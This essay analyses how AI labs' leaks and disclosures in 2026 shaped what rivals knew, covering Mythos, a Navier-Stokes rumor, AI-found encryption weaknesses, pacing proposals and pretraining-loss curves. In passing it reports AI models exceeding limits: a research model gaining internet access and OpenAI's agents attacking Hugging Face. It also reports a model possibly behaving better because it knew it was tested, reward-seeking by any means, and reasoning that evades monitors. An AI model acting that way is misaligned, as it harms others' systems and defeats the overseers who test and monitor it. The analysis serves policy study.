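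The best evidence that anyone moved staff because of R1 comes from press reports about Meta's teams. OpenAI's clearest change was in what it showed users, not how fast it worked. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers, the day after R1's release, but they had been preparing it for months, so the timing alone doesn't show that it was a response.

### Mythos before its announcement

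In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high capability" for cybersecurity. It also started a trusted-access program for cybersecurity that month, according to Ding. So OpenAI was already dealing with dangerous hacking abilities when news of Claude Mythos got out.

News of Anthropic's Mythos model leaked on March 26, twelve days before the official announcement. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post about Mythos. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which was larger and more expensive than the company's existing models and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic closed the store after Fortune alerted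 it, blamed human error, and confirmed that it was testing its most capable model so far.

By the next day, the drafts themselves had apparently appeared online. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two drafts that differed only in the model's name, which suggests that Anthropic was still choosing between Mythos and Capybara.

On April 7 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the vulnerabilities. Rivals already knew that the model existed and that Anthropic thought it was dangerous. The announcement gave them evidence of what the model had done and showed that Anthropic was worried enough to withhold a product it could have sold.

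OpenAI expanded its trusted-access program shortly afterwards. This may have been a response, but OpenAI had started the program in February and might have expanded it in April anyway. Ding notes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. The leak also makes any change hard to date, because OpenAI could have altered its plans in late March, or earlier if it had heard about Mythos from one of the customers testing it.

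Altman also responded in words on the Core Memory podcast, where he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports. The accusation concerns how Anthropic presented the model, so we can't infer from it whether Altman doubted what Mythos could do. We also can't infer that OpenAI was unconcerned, since a company alarmed by a rival's lead has a commercial reason to belittle that lead. But if rivals take a warning as an advertisement, it can be common knowledge that Anthropic issued the warning but not that Anthropic meant it.

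### When a leak becomes a public event

A company that announces a capability vouches for it and expects rivals to notice, but it can deny a leak or say nothing about it. Anthropic could have dismissed the Mythos post as an early marketing draft that exaggerated the results. Each rival would then have had to judge how much of the post to believe and guess how much the other rivals believed.

A leak can also give rivals details that the company would have left out of a warning. The draft described the model's size and high running costs, which suggested that Anthropic had made progress by building a bigger model. The information was still incomplete, since readers could not check the draft's claims about hacking.

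The greatest difference is that nobody knows how far a leak has spread. Two security researchers had separately found Anthropic's files, and others may have found them earlier. A rival that read the draft on March 25 would have known about Mythos without Anthropic realizing that it knew, as in state 2 of the earlier two-lab example. If two rivals had read it, neither would have known that the other had.

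Press coverage can remove that uncertainty if the outlet is prominent enough for every rival to expect the others to read it. Rivals usually also need confirmation from the company, or evidence they can check, to be sure that the others believe the article. Fortune published Anthropic's confirmation with its story, and trade articles repeated both, including SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to launch new ‘Claude Mythos’ model with advanced reasoning features* (2026) the next day. The model's existence was then probably common knowledge among the leading developers, but the size of its lead in hacking was not, because Anthropic's statement confirmed "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity without repeating the draft's claim that Mythos was far ahead.

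### A rumor about Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company began working on the problem after its researchers heard a rumor that others had already solved it. The problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million reward, asks whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that they can.

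The rumor came from a private collaboration between Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 22 | Alpöge and Buckmaster finish a computer check of their proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
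| September 1 | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones |
| September 3 | Buckmaster tells a mathematician at OpenAI that people are confused about which problem has been solved, but gives no details |
| September 5 | OpenAI's model solves Navier–Stokes |
| September 6 | OpenAI contacts the pair and learns that their result concerns Euler, not Navier–Stokes |
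| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof |

Nearly 100 AI agents solved an easier problem, a different version of the Euler question, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, where the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. The whole effort produced about 300 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models write). At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, that output would be worth $6 million, a small sum for a company with annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars.

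It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done without the rumor. OpenAI says a sudden improvement in the new model also inspired it, so it would probably have tried the model on famous problems before long. It says the effort later concentrated on Navier–Stokes because the agents had succeeded with Euler. According to Scientific American, however, Buckmaster said that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and, after hearing of the pair's work, turned to their approach, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI says it saw none of their work before publication, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations about the proof's origins.

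In both accounts, news of a rival changed what OpenAI did within days. They differ on whether OpenAI only started an effort sooner or also chose a better approach. OpenAI's logs could help settle this if they show when its agents first received prompts about an outside force and what plans existed before September 1.

The pair had used OpenAI's products in their research. OpenAI says that nobody accessed their data to solve the problem but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the resulting worry that researchers can't safely use the leading labs' tools on unpublished discoveries. AI companies use each other's products too, so they have the same reason to worry.

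The rumor also changed the pair's plans. They wanted to spend weeks making a barely readable proof clear enough for other mathematicians to follow, but they published it in rough form under outside pressure. This is clearer evidence of a changed release date than anything known about OpenAI's response to Mythos.

OpenAI had acted on a false belief, as the British Admiralty did in 1909. It thought the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and this led it to solve a problem they had not solved. A false rumor about a capability can therefore lead a developer to build it, if the developer comes to believe that the goal is within reach. If the pair had publicly announced what they had proved, OpenAI might have responded less strongly, or it might have pursued the same problem with better information.

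The episode is weaker evidence about safety. Whoever first solves a famous problem gets nearly all the credit, so mathematicians had an unusually strong reason to hurry, and a failed proof endangers nobody. OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout. It diverted a model it was already training, and its account gives no sign that the rumor led it to train a more powerful model sooner.

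### Secret weaknesses in encryption

By the summer of 2026, developers knew that AI could help break codes. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that researchers had found with Mythos. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other targeted a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

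VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked the labs to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the labs paused.

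The information stayed secret for months and then came out in pieces. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) traces most of the sequence. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (Martin, 2026) adds the British and Google statements of December 3.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | What outsiders could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Late November | Rumors that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption | Very little |
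| November 30 | Anthropic reports a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers | AI can find flaws in new standards, though outside experts think this attack impractical |
| December 2 | The NSA says AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use | More than one company has found something serious |
| December 3 | A British official says the discovery concerns algorithms in current use; Google says Chrome will stop trusting certificates signed with one called P-256 | P-256 may be affected |
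| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI say they separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics | At least two labs can do this, and the new standards do not share these weaknesses |

Google didn't explain why it had singled out P-256, so the choice may have been a precaution. But defenders can hardly replace a vulnerable system without drawing attention to it, and a foreign intelligence agency would surely notice which system they replaced first.

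The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), withheld the companies' methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The next day VandeHei reported that the private talks had been going on since summer. Rivals could then infer that the companies had made at least some of this progress with models several months old.

Knowing that the weaknesses exist is valuable even without the methods. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a common algorithm has a weakness AI could find, and a 20 percent chance that its own models would find such a weakness if it existed. A search then has a 1 percent chance of success. Once the government is sure that the weakness exists, the chance rises to 20 percent. If a search is worthwhile only above 10 percent, the announcement alone is enough to justify one. The two labs' separate successes matter because a single discovery might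 have been luck.

The warnings also urged everyone to replace the vulnerable systems. A rival might then hurry to find the weaknesses while they are still useful, or decide that the search is no longer worthwhile.

Other states learned all this quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued its own warning. In China, 北京日报's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026), in the official Beijing Daily, covered two American government statements on December 3. CGTN's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026) followed a day later on the state broadcaster's website. By then American officials could be sure that their Chinese counterparts knew about the discoveries, and Chinese officials could be sure that the Americans knew they knew.

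The labs may have known less than the government during the months of secrecy. Each knew what it had reported, but neither has said when it learned about the other's findings. When the NSA referred to "companies" on December 2, each lab learned that it was not alone, if it did not already know. The joint statement then made it common knowledge that both had found weaknesses.

Many people believed the threat was worse than the government said. Segal, in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, points to Elon Musk's post that older protocols were "no longer secure" and to a fall in the price of bitcoin. The government had said on the day of the NSA's warning that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even an investor who believed the government could have had reason to sell bitcoin if he expected others to panic.

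Anthropic and OpenAI clearly changed some of their defensive plans. They had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new encryption standards, and they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. But they were responding to their own discoveries rather than a rival's. Google cited the NSA's public call when it announced the change to Chrome, but it had also taken part in the private talks, so it may have decided earlier.

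The NSA was responding to confidential reports, not publicity, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report of December 3 that the agency had made the request in recent weeks, before rumors spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. The NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would work closely with it.

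The December announcements are only a few days old, so it is impossible to judge whether they have made anyone search harder for weaknesses, and it may remain impossible. When a company rushes out a new chatbot, outsiders can compare the release date with its earlier plans, but a government that assigned more people and computers to codebreaking on December 3 would keep both its old and new schedules secret.

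## Disclosures made to support restraint

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses in encryption so that others could protect themselves. People in the industry have also published statements and data to show rivals that they would slow down if the others did.

### Statements of concern and willingness

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. One of the center's aims was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took such risks seriously. It probably succeeded, because Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed, and each could see the others' names. But the statement didn't mention slowing down, and signing it didn't commit anyone to any action.

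In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so. Amodei also said he would prefer a slower pace. He blamed competition with China for the current pace, and said that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he and Hassabis could work things out between them.

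Both men described the preferences of a player in a stag hunt. Someone who expects the condition never to be met can safely make such a remark. The condition is also hard to meet. If a lab will pause only when five rivals do, and thinks each has an independent 90 percent chance of pausing, it should put the chance that all five pause at only 59 percent.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted labs to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

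The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. After July, each of these companies could be sure that influential people at the others wanted the option to slow down, and that the others knew the same about its own people. But the signers were not setting company policy, and they didn't ask their employers to slow down in the meantime. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A rival who read the statement would have learned that many people wanted to stop together, but that nobody expected anyone to go first.

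### Pauses that outsiders can't check

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed some cynical explanations for the slowdown at the leading labs. The labs might be trying to shut out competitors, cutting spending before going public, or running out of computing power. He also thought they might be frightened by what they were seeing.

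Ten days after announcing that pause, OpenAI began training the internal model that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This was consistent with the announcement, because the pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. But a rival that heard only that OpenAI was pausing could easily have assumed a broader pause.

OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company then paused more broadly. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

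This is better evidence of willingness than a signature, since OpenAI gave up 11 days of work on its best models. It also suggests OpenAI can stop quickly when it wants to. But OpenAI was responding to its own failure, so the episode is little evidence of whether it would stop because a rival had. Other labs also can't verify most of this for themselves.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a way to check such claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers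 much about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
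3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun working with evaluators. OpenAI has made the same commitment. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his admission that however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

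In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political commentator Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluators would be independent. He points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have desks inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees around them do will eventually apply for jobs there, and that those who earn as much will depend on money from the company's backers. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud Andersen failed to stop.

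Amodei had asked governments to require other companies to accept evaluators, which would meet part of this objection but would not settle who pays the evaluators. Competitors would also learn nothing from evaluators who report only to the company they are inspecting. If evaluators could promptly announce that a company had stopped training, its competitors would find out sooner, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model reduces the trust a firm needs to stop first.

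### What pretraining loss measures

On November 22, OpenAI disclosed a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Companies usually keep this information secret. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

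A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, the same as if it had given each token 1/4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens, so its perplexity is 4. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, here about 1.39. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69.

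Pachocki wants developers to use this number to set common limits. Each lab would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has some advantages for this purpose because it summarizes many abilities at once, doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. That prevents a model from scoring well by memorizing the code, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Another lab that tested on its own code might get a lower loss because that code is easier to predict. Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses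 per token are 0.8 and 1.

### Different readings of OpenAI's curve

Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Someone worried about AI self-improvement could take the acceleration as a sign that it had begun.

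gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offered a less alarming explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up. On this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a third possibility from the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that the curve's shape might come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

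Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, including unreleased models, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's progress therefore sped up about two and a half times, compared with seven times for OpenAI. If AI's help with research explained all of OpenAI's acceleration, one might expect a more similar change at Anthropic, whose models are about as capable. The difference gives some support to the catching-up explanation, but Anthropic also sped up, and both rates depend on a few models.

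### Anthropic's reply

Others soon pressed Anthropic to publish its own figures, including Mowshowitz, who also called on Google to do so. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), writing that he was "responding in kind". Kaplan gave OpenAI's post as his reason, which is firmer evidence of a response than the timing of a product launch. Both he and Pachocki had signed the July statement.

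Besides the loss, Kaplan published figures for individual models, which the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
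| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI's internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not published |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's losses look far lower, but that doesn't mean its models predict better. The capability scores are closer to a common scale, though Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones.

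The exchange confirmed that both companies had internal models well ahead of their released ones. OpenAI learned that Anthropic's scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, but Anthropic did not learn how OpenAI's internal model would score on the same index. A hasty reader might compare Anthropic's internal model, at 186.3, with OpenAI's public one, at 176.4, and wrongly conclude that Anthropic was ten points ahead. If OpenAI's staff worry that investors will make that mistake, a disclosure meant to support restraint could increase the pressure to release something.

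### Why Kaplan opposes a limit on loss alone

Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that labs need shared measures, and he would keep loss as an early warning. His first objection to using loss as the limit is that it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable.

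He also thinks companies could easily get around it. A developer could make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, by changing how training ends or by testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a capability score look worse is harder, because the company has to weaken a product it wants to sell or lie about the results.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead labs to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, scores for bad behavior fell as the pretrained model grew stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that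 it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for that reason.

OpenAI has reason to worry about pretraining in particular, because it found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could use the time under a limit to find better training methods and might then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

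The case against loss as the only limit is strong, since the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is large and the figures on one side of the comparison are OpenAI's own. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 without a matching speedup in its capability scores, so the relation between loss and capability may also be changing. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use extra output when working on a problem.

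Computing power would be a poor substitute for loss. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold at which California and New York safety laws apply to a model. The disclosure will help legislators, but it will also encourage rivals short of chips, which now know that they can reach the frontier with less computing power.

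### The limits each company prefers

On November 30 both companies went further than proposing measurement. TNW's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would change over time. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using perplexity to measure how far AI exceeds human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

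The same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and was not reacting to an incident. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

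*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates a much smaller effect. Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress with a mathematical model. In that model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay and the later training run benefits from it. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A 14-day wait after every new model would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks.

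These estimates affect how much a rival should trust Anthropic. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that Anthropic would stop if others did. If 60 percent of willing labs and 40 percent of unwilling ones would announce such a delay, the rival should raise its estimate only to 60 percent after the announcement. If the delay were so damaging that only 10 percent of unwilling labs would accept it, but still 60 percent of willing ones, the estimate should rise to 86 percent. The announcement may even have been profitable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, though one morning's price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

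The two companies also mean different things by slowing down. If OpenAI limited pretraining and did more reinforcement learning, it would be following its own proposal, but Kaplan's argument implies that Anthropic would see this as racing in a more dangerous way. If Anthropic observed its waiting period and then trained a model with a much lower loss, OpenAI could make the same complaint.

### Who would gain, and who is missing

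Karpf calls Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He says the company was already winning the race and wasn't worried enough to delay going public. He grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but expects him to revise the proposals when they get in Anthropic's way.

A leader that gains from a slowdown has a selfish reason to keep its word, so its stated willingness to slow down is more believable, but its rivals have less reason to join. How much the leader gains depends on the kind of limit. A limit on loss stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, while an equal waiting period for everyone tends to preserve the leader's advantage. Anthropic scores highest on its own index and prefers the waiting period, which fits Karpf's suspicion. But the flaws Kaplan found in a loss limit are real even if Anthropic benefits from pointing them out.

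Anthropic's example may also encourage both restraint and racing. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices, and he concedes that this works best for a company in the lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that when Anthropic stays in the lead to influence other companies, it induces them to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices.

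Most other developers are outside the exchange. By December 5 no other leading American company had disclosed a comparable record, although Altman and Elon Musk had responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Several labs had agreed to develop safety standards under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but that agreement did not commit them to stopping.

Chinese developers can read everything the Americans publish (机器之心 reported Kaplan's figures within hours), but they have less reason to find it reassuring. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and he wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports while it seeks cooperation. A Chinese reader could conclude that American labs are willing to slow down only as long as they stay ahead. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting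 AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't limit either side.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would have American companies pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate. As a signal, a pause would require a much larger sacrifice than an essay. If the negotiations failed, Lifland would resume development, but the pause would have used up some of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

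### What the rivals know about each other now

The disclosures have made some things common knowledge among the leading American developers, or close to it, and left others uncertain.

| Subject | Common knowledge, or close to it | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic say they want shared limits | Whether either would accept the other's version |
| Capability | Both have internal models well ahead of their public ones | Whose internal model is better |
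| Stopping | OpenAI has reported a pause and Anthropic a delay | How much either slowed its progress |
| Other developers | Many of their employees want the option to slow down | Whether the companies would keep to a limit |

The uncertainty about capability would be the easiest to reduce. The loss curves fail the four-part test for public evaluations mainly because their losses aren't comparable between labs. An evaluator with access to several companies could run all their pretrained models on the same secret text and calculate the loss per character instead of per token, since the models use different tokens. It could then announce whether every model's loss was above an agreed limit without revealing which was closest to it. American labs can already run such a test on any pretrained model whose weights a Chinese developer has published.

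It is harder to establish that a developer has stopped. Anthropic's delay in training its new model should last until January 2027, and its rivals would ordinarily learn nothing about the model until Anthropic released or described it months later. Even then, they would not know when training began. Anthropic's evaluators could publicly report the start date, but to judge whether the delay had slowed Anthropic down, they would also have to follow the research it did while it waited.
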